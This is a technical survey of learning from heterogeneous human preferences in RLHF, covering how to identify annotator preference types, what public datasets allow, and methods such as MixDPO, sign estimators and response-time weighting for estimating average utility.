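### Choosing the number of types

The simulation of EM-DPO used the correct number of types, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. The developer can't choose the number by likelihood alone, because adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood. One common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood for every unknown. With 20 features, another type adds 21 unknowns, so with 1,000 annotators it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 73 to be worth including.

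Standard significance tests are unreliable for checking whether the data contain a second type, because the shares of two identical types can't be identified and the usual tables for comparing models don't allow for this. An analyst can instead simulate many datasets from the fitted one-type model and check how often adding a second type improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data.

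The covariances also give a way to estimate the number of types. In the setting of Oh and Shah, this number equals the rank of the matrix they build from pairs of answers, which is the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce the matrix. With finite data, noise adds small patterns, which may hide a type that is rare or closely resembles another.

A developer can also test the model on annotators who weren't in the training data, using some of each person's answers to estimate their type and then predicting the rest. The improvement over a model with one type may be tiny even when the types are real. In the opening example, guessing that a person will repeat their first answer is right 53.0% of the time at δ = 0.5 and 50.8% at δ = 0.25, compared with 50% for a model with one type. A test set of a few hundred people would be too small to detect either improvement.

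The number of types that predicts best may also differ from the true number. Park and colleagues bound the loss from using a limited number of clusters to serve people. Adding clusters makes the people within each one more alike but also adds coefficients to estimate. The best number of clusters therefore rises with the number of answers per person, even if the population stays the same.

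## Do RLHF datasets meet the conditions, and what types have been found?

Most public datasets don't meet the theorems' conditions, usually because they lack annotator labels or prompts that several people answered. Researchers have sorted real annotators into groups, and knowing a person's group often helps predict their answers. But the results would be much the same if tastes varied smoothly, so these studies don't show that the groups are distinct preference types.

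### What the datasets record

Researchers built two datasets to study disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four chatbots. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries pick their favourite of four responses. The paper compares this dataset with PRISM and with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of paired responses (HH stands for helpful and harmless).

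UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, see two models' responses and vote for one. They can also declare a tie, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes. The Arena user counts below come from *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which analyses one public release of the votes.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena (one release) |
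|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 | about 115 | an AI model | 13,383 |
| Annotator labels | yes | yes | no | none needed | yes |
| Comparisons per annotator | median 19 | median 67 | unknown | not applicable | 25 or more for only 115 users |
| Responses per prompt | up to 4, later 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| People per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 1 | none | no planned overlap |
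| Form of answer | rating from 1 to 100 | favourite | winner | ratings on four criteria | winner or tie |

HH-RLHF may have the most answers per person. If 115 annotators made all 169,352 comparisons, they averaged nearly 1,500 each, enough to study many of them individually. But the public data don't record who made which comparison. With only two responses per prompt and no annotator labels, researchers can identify types only if they describe the responses by features and assume that noise is logistic and that no two types have opposite tastes.

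The Arena release labels its users, but fewer than 1% voted at least 25 times. The Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) omits voters' identities, and one person may have cast many votes. The theorem about two logistic types could still apply to the models themselves, as explained earlier, but only if the logistic formula holds. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that votes between closely related models depart from that formula. Differences between voters could explain this, but so could an effect of the models' similarity on every vote, and the Arena data can't separate the two.

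UltraFeedback has no human annotators, so any types in it belong to the rating model or to the criteria it applied.

PRISM is better suited to identifying types because it labels each comparison with the person who made it, which stops opposite tastes from cancelling. Two comparisons per person are enough in principle if features describe the responses. But people's tastes must also be independent of the features they see, and in PRISM they aren't. Participants choose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that older people asked more about elections and travel. After the first turn, both responses come from the model that the participant rated highest, so people with different tastes judge different responses. An analyst can drop the later turns, but a typical participant then has only six comparisons.

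Of the five datasets, only Community Alignment has several people answer the same prompts by design. Three labelled answers per person from a shared pool of prompts can identify types without features or the logistic formula. However, that result assumes unlimited data, and in this dataset few annotators answered the same pair of prompts. If exactly ten randomly chosen annotators had answered each of the 2,582 shared prompts, fewer than 3% of pairs of prompts would have an annotator in common. In practice the analyst needs features for this dataset too. The four-way choices help because they stop opposite tastes from cancelling out.

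A survey in the same paper comes much closer to what the theorems require. Each of 15,000 people saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60, and picked a favourite from four responses to each prompt. Any two prompts therefore have about 1,600 respondents in common, and any three have about 500.

### Responses that are too alike

Labels don't help identify preference types if the responses don't differ in the way people's preferences do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the chatbot writes only secular answers, nobody's choices can reveal this difference, because the features in the theorems don't vary in the direction that separates the two groups.

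They measured the problem on two dimensions that researchers use to describe how values differ around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. When models wrote sets of four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Asking a model for four responses that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

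To test how this affects learning, they had a language model choose between pairs of responses according to one value, then trained other models on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than untrained ones only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the more varied responses, they did so about 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled both sets, so inconsistent annotators can't explain the difference.

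Using many models doesn't solve this problem. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's opening responses come from 21 models, while a single model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment.

### Groups among real annotators

The 15,000-person survey found wide variation in values but no obvious groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave each person a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, with 0.5 for balanced responses. Overall, the scores form a single hump near the middle.

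A single hump in the distribution of people's averages doesn't rule out types. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or about seven per dimension if evenly split, and an average of seven noisy choices is imprecise. Two equally common types with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 would still produce one hump.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for groups directly. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model learned to predict ratings from such descriptions. A clustering algorithm then chose two, four or eight of 100 candidate descriptions to make predictions as accurate as possible when each person was assigned the best-fitting one. To test the groups, the researchers assigned new people to them using some of each person's ratings,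 then predicted the rest. They repeated this with five random divisions of the raters.

Grouping people worked best on a survey of American opinions and on DICES, in which 160 people judged the toxicity of chatbot conversations. Giving the model a person's own earlier ratings improved its predictions, and two groups achieved 60% of that improvement on DICES and 51% on the opinion survey. Eight groups did about as well as a separate description for every person.

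In the opinion survey, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the algorithm had no demographic data. The DICES groups cut across every demographic category. On PRISM, the descriptions contrast people who like simple answers with people who like nuanced and comprehensive ones. These results are noisy, though, because each person made only about six comparisons.

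The 60% figure for DICES sounds like good evidence for two types, but it's close to what we would expect if there were none. One of the two groups tolerates offensive language and the other reacts strongly to it, which could simply be the two halves of a smooth scale. If sensitivity follows a normal distribution, splitting people at the middle explains 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. The best division into eight groups explains about 97%. (Variance isn't the measure that Sorensen and colleagues use, but the two are roughly proportional when differences between people have small effects on their ratings.)

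Grouping improved predictions reliably across the five random divisions, but the groups may have differed between divisions, since different groups could predict equally well.

Groups of annotators can be real without matching demographics, but a mismatch isn't evidence that they are real, because clusters that arose from noise would also be unrelated to demographics. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts annotators who labelled tweets for sexism into three clusters. Among the English-language annotators, the clusters had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The paper cites this as a reason to use behavioural clusters instead of demographic groups.

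Some groupings are based on something other than preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking*, for example, reports three clusters among the 115 most active Arena users, based on how they write their prompts.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) looks for shared dimensions of preference in PRISM rather than groups of people. It models each person's utility as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions and chooses the number of functions by how well the model predicts held-out choices. The base functions aren't uniquely identified, because we could replace two of them with their sum and difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and leave every prediction unchanged.

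The best evidence on whether individual preferences last comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another was trained on the same ratings but also had a small set of parameters for each participant.

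Participants preferred the personalized model's opening response 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. After longer conversations, there was no significant difference in how often they ranked each model first. On a 100-point scale, the personalized model scored about 1.5 points higher.

So a person's own answers from two years earlier added little to everyone else's. People may want much the same things, or the personalized model may have had too little to learn from, since it typically had six conversations per person and the responses in them were often alike. What people say they want seems fairly stable. 92% agreed that their 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour still reflected their preferences, though seeing their own words probably encouraged agreement. More studies of this kind would help, but *Pluralistic Alignment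 in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that data following the same people over time remain scarce.

### Groups that researchers create

Many papers test their methods on simulated people, because the researchers then know the true groups. The EM-DPO experiments described earlier do this, and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* does it with three groups of 20 simulated raters. The paper describes each rater by the length and average embedding of the responses they preferred, then clusters the raters. Of the cluster counts from two to six, three gave the clearest separation.

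The clusters only partly matched the true groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance). This is a modest result, given that the groups prefer answers of different lengths and raters follow their group's preference at least 80% of the time.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, training a separate reward model for each cluster raised accuracy to 67.9%, from 46.9% with a single model. The gain looks large partly because the single model did worse than chance. The paper also attributes the low accuracy for two of the three simulated groups to their minority status, even though all three were the same size.

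Language models that simulate real people aren't a good substitute for human annotators. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) clusters survey respondents and their simulated counterparts separately and finds little agreement between the two sets of clusters.

In a second part of the PRISM-X study, GPT-4o simulated each participant. Its rankings reproduced the overall popularity of the four models with a correlation of 0.99. But even after reading a participant's conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. A simulation can therefore reproduce pooled preferences well but still get individual preferences wrong, and an analyst needs those individual preferences to find types.

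### What does MixDPO measure?

MixDPO fits a distribution of preference strength to pairs without using annotator labels. It assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that each comparison has a random positive strength β. If Δr is the reward gap in favour of response A, the probability of choosing A is the average of σ(βΔr) over β. Imai and colleagues assume that β follows a lognormal or gamma distribution and learn the distribution's parameters while training the language model. The variance of β falls quickly on HH-RLHF and tends to stay higher on PRISM and Community Alignment. They conclude that MixDPO can measure a dataset's heterogeneity.

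If we knew the reward gaps, we could recover the distribution of the strength β from the shape of the choice curve, as in the section on features, because strengths are always positive and so cannot cancel each other. But MixDPO has to learn the rewards from the same choices. Suppose A beats B 88% of the time. The strength could always be 1, with a reward gap of 2, or it could be 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half, with a gap of 2.41. With only two responses to the prompt, both explanations fit equally well.

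Comparisons with a third response can distinguish a constant strength from mixed strengths. If A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, a constant strength implies that A beats C 98.2% of the time, whereas the mixed strengths imply 95.9%. PRISM and Community Alignment have prompts with three or more responses, but HH-RLHF doesn't, so its estimated distribution has to come from the assumed lognormal or gamma shape and from how the network carries rewards over from one prompt to another. The estimate may also reflect the starting values, since training makes only one pass through about 55,000 comparisons.

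The variance of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, which makes it hard to compare between datasets. Doubling every reward gap and halving every strength β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged but divides the variance of β by four. On HH-RLHF, Imai and colleagues found a lower mean as well as a lower variance, which is what a change of scale would produce. Dividing the standard deviation of β by its mean would remove the effect of scale.

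Even a correct estimate of β wouldn't describe differences between people. MixDPO draws a new strength for every comparison, so it can't distinguish a careless click from an annotator who never cares much. It also can't represent opposite tastes, because β is never negative. It would treat the earlier 70/30 split between opposite tastes as if 40% of people cared and 60% were indifferent. The results would therefore show wide variation in how much people care, when they all care equally and disagree about what is good.

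The resulting models often win more comparisons. On PRISM, the gamma version raised one model's win rate from 51.1% to 62.3%, a gain of about 11 points. But an appendix lists 58.7% and 64.0% for the same model and settings, a gain of about five points. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version lowered the same model's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%.

Information about annotators can help separate strength from reward. In the model discussed earlier, Liu, Lu and Sun estimate annotators' reliability from age, education, familiarity with chatbots and other attributes. They set the scale by fixing the effect of one attribute in advance. On 42,306 pairs from PRISM, they found that people aged 45 to 54 were more reliable than the baseline group, and that people unsure whether they had used a chatbot directly were less reliable. They calculated their narrow margins of error as if the pairs were independent, although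 one person's ratings of four responses can produce six pairs. Their model also uses one reward function for everyone, so a group that wants something different will look unreliable.

### Why better predictions don't show that types are real

If two models of a population give the same choice probabilities, they predict new choices equally well. The section on repeated answers described a population with two types and another with three that give the same probabilities for up to three answers per person. If an analyst uses each person's first two answers to predict the third, the two models will therefore be equally accurate, however many new people are tested.

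A fourth comparison per person separates these populations, but only slightly. The share of people who pick the detailed answer all four times is 39.4% in the first population and 40.9% in the second, so a reliable test needs about 9,000 annotators.

Predictions can also improve because they capture a rater's temporary state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether shifts in that state, as well as stable preferences, affect the answers. PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average. If someone was tired or irritable throughout, that could affect all their answers and look like a lasting preference. Holding out some of those answers for testing wouldn't expose the error, because they come from the same session.

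There is some direct evidence that raters are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person saw an identical prompt and response twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only pairs of scores at least 15 points apart, so the count doesn't show how common such changes are.

A convincing test would start with labelled annotators who answer randomly assigned prompts from a common set. The analyst would randomly split the annotators in half and fit each half separately, from many random starts. Real types should appear in both halves with similar shares and utilities.

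Types that recur could still be slices of a smooth scale, because a model with types would divide the same scale in similar places each time. The analyst therefore also needs to fit a model with a smooth distribution of tastes and see which of the two better predicts how often new people give each full pattern of answers. If many people are near a few points and hardly anyone is in between, the model with types should predict better. The survey with 60 prompts has enough overlap to try this comparison.

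Finally, the analyst should return to the same people after several weeks with new prompts. If the types last, each person's type from the first round should predict their new choices. PRISM-X shows this is feasible, since more than a third of the original participants came back after two years.

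## What can be learned when the types cannot be recovered?

Even when the types cannot be recovered, pooled comparisons show what share of the population would choose each of two responses, and a reward model can turn those shares into a ranking. Average utility also depends on how much people care, so it is harder to learn and usually requires an extra assumption or another kind of data. Without either, the analyst can still put bounds on average utility, and these are sometimes narrow enough to make a decision.

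### What a single reward model learns

Pooled comparisons give one percentage for each pair of answers that annotators compared. If 60% choose the detailed answer over the short one, a developer can expect the same split among new people from the same population, whatever types it contains.

A reward model has only one utility per response, so it can't always reproduce these percentages. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and weight each pair by how often annotators compared it. For the earlier example with two types and three responses, the fit looks like this if annotators compare every pair equally often:

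| | Detailed over short | Technical over detailed | Technical over short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled result | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Fitted model | 63% | 73% | 82% |

More data doesn't remove the error that arises when comparisons don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found an average error of 6.6 percentage points for such data, compared with 2.8 points for data that followed the formula.

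The fit gets each response's total wins right. The detailed answer beats the short one 60% of the time and the technical one 30% of the time, which adds up to an average of 0.9 wins over the two comparisons. The fitted figures are 63% and 27%, which also add up to 0.9. The totals match because, at the best fit, no small change in a response's utility can improve the likelihood, and this is true only when predicted wins equal actual wins.

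The ranking follows from the win totals. A response with a higher fitted utility than another also has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must have won more often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted utilities therefore rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. When people have firm rankings, the Borda count measures a response's average position in them.

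A developer who needs one policy for everybody might reasonably want the response with the best average position, measured by the Borda count, but that depends on which responses are compared with each other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally common types and three responses. One type has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for the responses, and the other has 3, 9 and 4. Suppose the first two responses appear equally often in the data. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second has the highest Borda count. If the third makes up 4%, the first has the highest count, although nobody's preferences have changed.

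The same paper looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using utilities estimated for groups of different political leanings. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The utilities depend on an assumed choice model, so these figures are better evidence of how easily the rankings change than of what the groups want.

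The Borda count can also favour a response that nobody likes much. In another example from the paper, three equally common types have these utilities for summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but wins 50.3% of its comparisons, slightly more than the others. Suppose the starting model writes all three equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1. A model trained on the fitted reward would write the medium summary 36% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained on average utility.

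Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if each person's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. A population of types usually violates independence, because someone who likes one long answer more than average tends to like other long answers more too. The two rankings can differ even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

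### Why don't pooled comparisons reveal average utility?

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the minority, this information may determine whether they can afford college. Including it would raise average utility, but most of the feedback would be against it.

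Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a numerical version, in which 70% of people mildly prefer A to B and 30% strongly prefer B. If the utility gaps in favour of A are 1 and −5, A wins 0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−5), or 51.4% of comparisons. A population in which everybody leans very slightly toward A gives the same result:

| Population | Choose A | Average gap in favour of A |
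|---|---|---|
| 70% with a gap of 1, 30% with −5 | 51.4% | −0.80 |
| Everyone with a gap of 0.055 | 51.4% | 0.055 |

A developer who wants to maximize average utility should give everyone B in the first population and A in the second. The data are identical, so no training method can make both choices correctly.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons for every population. But the ranking can be learned for almost every population of exactly two logistic types, because the earlier theorem on pairs shows that comparisons among at least five responses identify the population and therefore its average utilities.

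Features can also help, even when opposite tastes hide the types. As we saw earlier, the slope of the choice curve for nearly identical responses gives the average taste. Suppose the developer can write a version of A that differs from B only a tenth as much, so that the gaps shrink to 0.1 and −0.5. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so choice probabilities change almost in proportion to the gaps, and strong preferences count almost in full. The milder version wins 48.1% of the time, so B now wins most comparisons, in line with average utility.

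Showing that 48.1% is below 50% takes about 5,300 answers. The method also requires people to follow the logistic formula when the two responses are almost the same, but people may stop noticing the difference.

Without such pairs, the analyst can still bound average utility by assuming a limit on how strongly anyone feels. If nobody's gap exceeds 5 in either direction, a 51.4% result is compatible with an average gap anywhere from −0.95 to 1.17. A larger majority can settle the direction:

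| Largest gap anyone has | Majority for A that guarantees a positive average |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 52.7% |
| 5 | above 63.3% |
| 10 | above 73.9% |

In the worst case, a minority always has a gap at the limit and the majority has a moderate gap. With a limit of 5, for example, 26% may have a gap of −5 and 74% a gap of 1.76. A then wins 63.3% of the time, and the average gap is zero.

### Is average utility the right target?

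The numbers in these examples rest on the assumption that people's utilities are comparable. A large utility gap may reflect strong feelings or just consistent answers. Averaging the gaps gives more influence to people who answer consistently, which is fair only if consistency reflects how much they care.

There is still a technical argument for the average. Comparisons leave a free constant in each type's utilities, and a rule for combining types shouldn't depend on it. Suppose one type has utilities of 0 for A and 1 for B, and another has 1 for A and 0 for B. A rule that looks only at the worst-off type ranks the responses equally. If we add 1 to both of the first type's utilities, the same rule picks A, even though no choice probability has changed.

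*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, a rule that scores each response using only the types' utilities for that response avoids this problem only if it is a weighted average of those utilities. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off type can avoid the problem by choosing a common reference point, such as each type's utility for the current model's answer, but this choice is a value judgement that can't be derived from the comparisons.

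### Assuming symmetric tastes

Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric around their average, which lets them recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons. For any two options A and B, symmetry means that each group whose utility gap (A's utility minus B's) is some amount above the average is matched by an equally large group whose gap is the same amount below it. If the average gap is zero, the matched groups cancel out and the vote splits evenly. If it is positive, more than half choose A. The majority on every pair therefore agrees with average utility.

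The sign estimator fits the utility function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible. Standard training also penalizes a model for getting the size of a majority wrong, which can distort the ranking even when tastes are symmetric. Suppose half the population has coefficients of 2 on length and −1 on formality, and the other half has 0 and 1. The average coefficients are 1 on length and 0 on formality, so the average person is neutral about formality. But if the feature differences are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, standard training gives formality about 23% as much weight as length.

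This happens because standard training weights people's tastes by how often they face a close call. The people who care about both features have stronger tastes and fewer close calls, so their coefficients get about two-thirds the weight of everyone else's. Under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, this weight is inversely proportional to the strength of a person's tastes, so the person's influence levels off as their tastes get stronger, but doesn't disappear. The paper's conclusion that people with extremely strong tastes end up being ignored therefore overstates this effect.

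Symmetry is a natural assumption when tastes are normally distributed, as in many mixed logit models, but a poor one for distinct types, because two types are symmetric around their average only if they have equal shares. The sign estimator therefore fails in the 70/30 example, where it follows the 51.4% majority and chooses A.

The sign estimator may still do better than standard training when symmetry fails. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, based on real survey respondents, who compared answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and they didn't make the simulated tastes symmetric. The sign estimator disagreed with average utility on about 8% of pairs, against 12% for standard training. It also beat an EM algorithm that used annotator labels to fit two, three or five types. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences, and PRISM-X showed that a language model can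 match a population's overall preferences while getting individuals wrong.

The method also needs more data. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual √n rate.

### Using two answers from the same annotator

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* replaces the symmetry assumption with annotator labels. If m is the average utility gap and V is the variance of the gap across people, the pooled probability is approximately

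P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training leaves out the last term. The correction estimates V from the covariance of two answers by the same person, the measure of lasting disagreement described earlier, divided by the square of σ′(m), the slope of the logistic curve. Annotators don't have to repeat a question, because a model can learn from their answers to different questions how likely one person is to give any two answers.

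The approximation works well when people's gaps are fairly close together:

| Population | True average gap | Standard estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with a gap of 3, half with 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.10 |
| 70% with a gap of 1, 30% with −5 | −0.80 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In the 70/30 example, the correction moves the estimate further in the wrong direction. The formula uses only the variance of tastes, and the terms it leaves out are too large to ignore when the minority is this extreme.

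A developer who knows the annotators' types from another source, such as a questionnaire, can find the average gap exactly. For each pair of responses, the developer collects one answer from every type and keeps only the unanimous results. For example, if a panel has seven people with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of −5, then under Bradley–Terry the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B are e^(7 − 15), or e^(−8). Dividing the exponent by the ten people gives −0.8, which is the average gap.

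However, only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. The paper proves that, with more than three equally common types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and converges to the right policy must discard the disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the data, but this also requires knowing the types.

In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training on unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers redrew the simulated answers to each pair until everyone agreed, which would be very expensive with real annotators.

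### Response times as a measure of intensity

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate average utility even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for A or B builds up as a random walk. The walk drifts at a rate v proportional to A's utility minus B's, and the person chooses A if it reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the choices still follow Bradley–Terry. The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which gets shorter as the preference gets stronger.

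These times distinguish the two populations that choose A 51.4% of the time. Suppose that people with a gap of 0.055 take 10 seconds on average, not counting reading time:

| Population | Average time when choosing A | Average time when choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a gap of 0.055 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 70% with a gap of 1, 30% with −5 | 9.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

In the divided population, most people who choose B feel strongly about it, so they decide quickly. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns each response time into a weight, positive for A and negative for B. If the threshold is known, the average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the average drift, whatever the distribution of tastes. If the threshold is unknown, they estimate it mainly from the fastest responses, and they prove that the method still gives the right answer with enough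 data. The method also recovers the average coefficients when utility depends on measured features.

The method works without symmetric tastes or annotator labels, but it requires everyone to have the same threshold. A cautious person with strong preferences may take as long as a decisive person with weak ones. Long texts are also a problem because reading may take up most of the recorded time. Careless clicks could be especially harmful, since a few very fast answers can distort the estimated threshold.

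The evidence from real people comes from choices about money rather than text. Echenique and colleagues reanalysed 13,793 decisions by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 decisions, their estimate of the average tastes was about 4 degrees from the target direction when they used response times as well as choices, and 6 to 7 degrees from it when they used choices alone. Both estimates are close, so the practical gain was small. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, but a developer could start logging them with little effort and test the method on text.

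### Bounds on shares

A developer may care less about average utility than about how many people have a particular preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, and everyone has a firm ranking. The share that ranks A first can't exceed 60%, because these people must prefer A in both comparisons. It can't be below 20% either, because at most 40% prefer B to A and at most 40% prefer C to A. Both extremes are possible:

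| Ranking | Smallest share for A | Largest share for A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 20% | 60% |
| B, then A, then C | 40% | 0% |
| C, then A, then B | 40% | 0% |
| A last | 0% | 40% |

These bounds are enough to decide whether to keep A available if the developer wants to do so as long as at least 15% of people rank it first, but not whether to make A the default if that requires at least half of people to rank it first.

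Sher and colleagues show how to calculate such bounds in general. The unknowns are the shares of all possible rankings, which must be at least zero, sum to one and reproduce the observed choice probabilities. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing a sum under such constraints, finds the smallest and largest possible share for any set of rankings. The bounds are the best possible given the data, but the program soon becomes too large to solve as the number of responses grows.

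Whether another comparison helps depends on its result. If 50% prefer B to C, the share that ranks A first can still be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If 90% prefer B to C, at most 10% can rank C first, A second and B third, so at least 50% must rank A first, which is enough to make A the default. Asking people to pick their favourite from all three responses would measure this share directly.

These bounds hold for any mix of firm rankings but do not account for noise. If some people choose at random, the bounds apply to the rankings that would explain their choices, which may not be lasting preferences.

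### One policy, several policies or more questions?

A developer with a good estimate of average utility can choose the best single response to give everybody, but can't tell how much people would gain from separate policies. In the 70/30 example, giving everyone B is better on average than giving everyone A. Giving each type its favourite instead of B raises average utility by 0.7, because the 70% who prefer A each gain 1. If everyone instead had a gap of −0.8, the average would be the same, but separate policies would gain nothing. The developer can use repeated answers to check whether the disagreement is lasting enough to make separate policies worth considering, but must still find out which policy suits each user.

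One way around this is to let users choose. Sher and colleagues prove that choices from menus reveal how many people prefer one set of responses to another, even when the shares of the individual rankings remain unknown. Suppose a developer can offer either short and medium answers or medium and long ones. The developer only needs to ask people to pick their favourite of the three. Those who pick short are better off with the first set, those who pick long with the second, and those who pick medium do equally well with either. The developer can then decide which styles to offer without knowing any user's type.

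Reward models can also help researchers decide which responses to ask more questions about. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that estimate a distribution of utilities for each response, so a wide distribution marks a response on which judgements may differ. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two datasets without labelling which was which.

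Like MixDPO's estimates on the same dataset, these distributions partly reflect the shape that the researchers assumed, and ordinary noise can widen them. A wide distribution is a good reason to show the same comparison to several labelled annotators, but it isn't evidence of distinct types.

A developer who can't ask more questions could use the distributions to choose a more cautious policy for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its estimated distribution, which penalizes responses that might be very bad by some standard. On pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time, and the cautious score reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.
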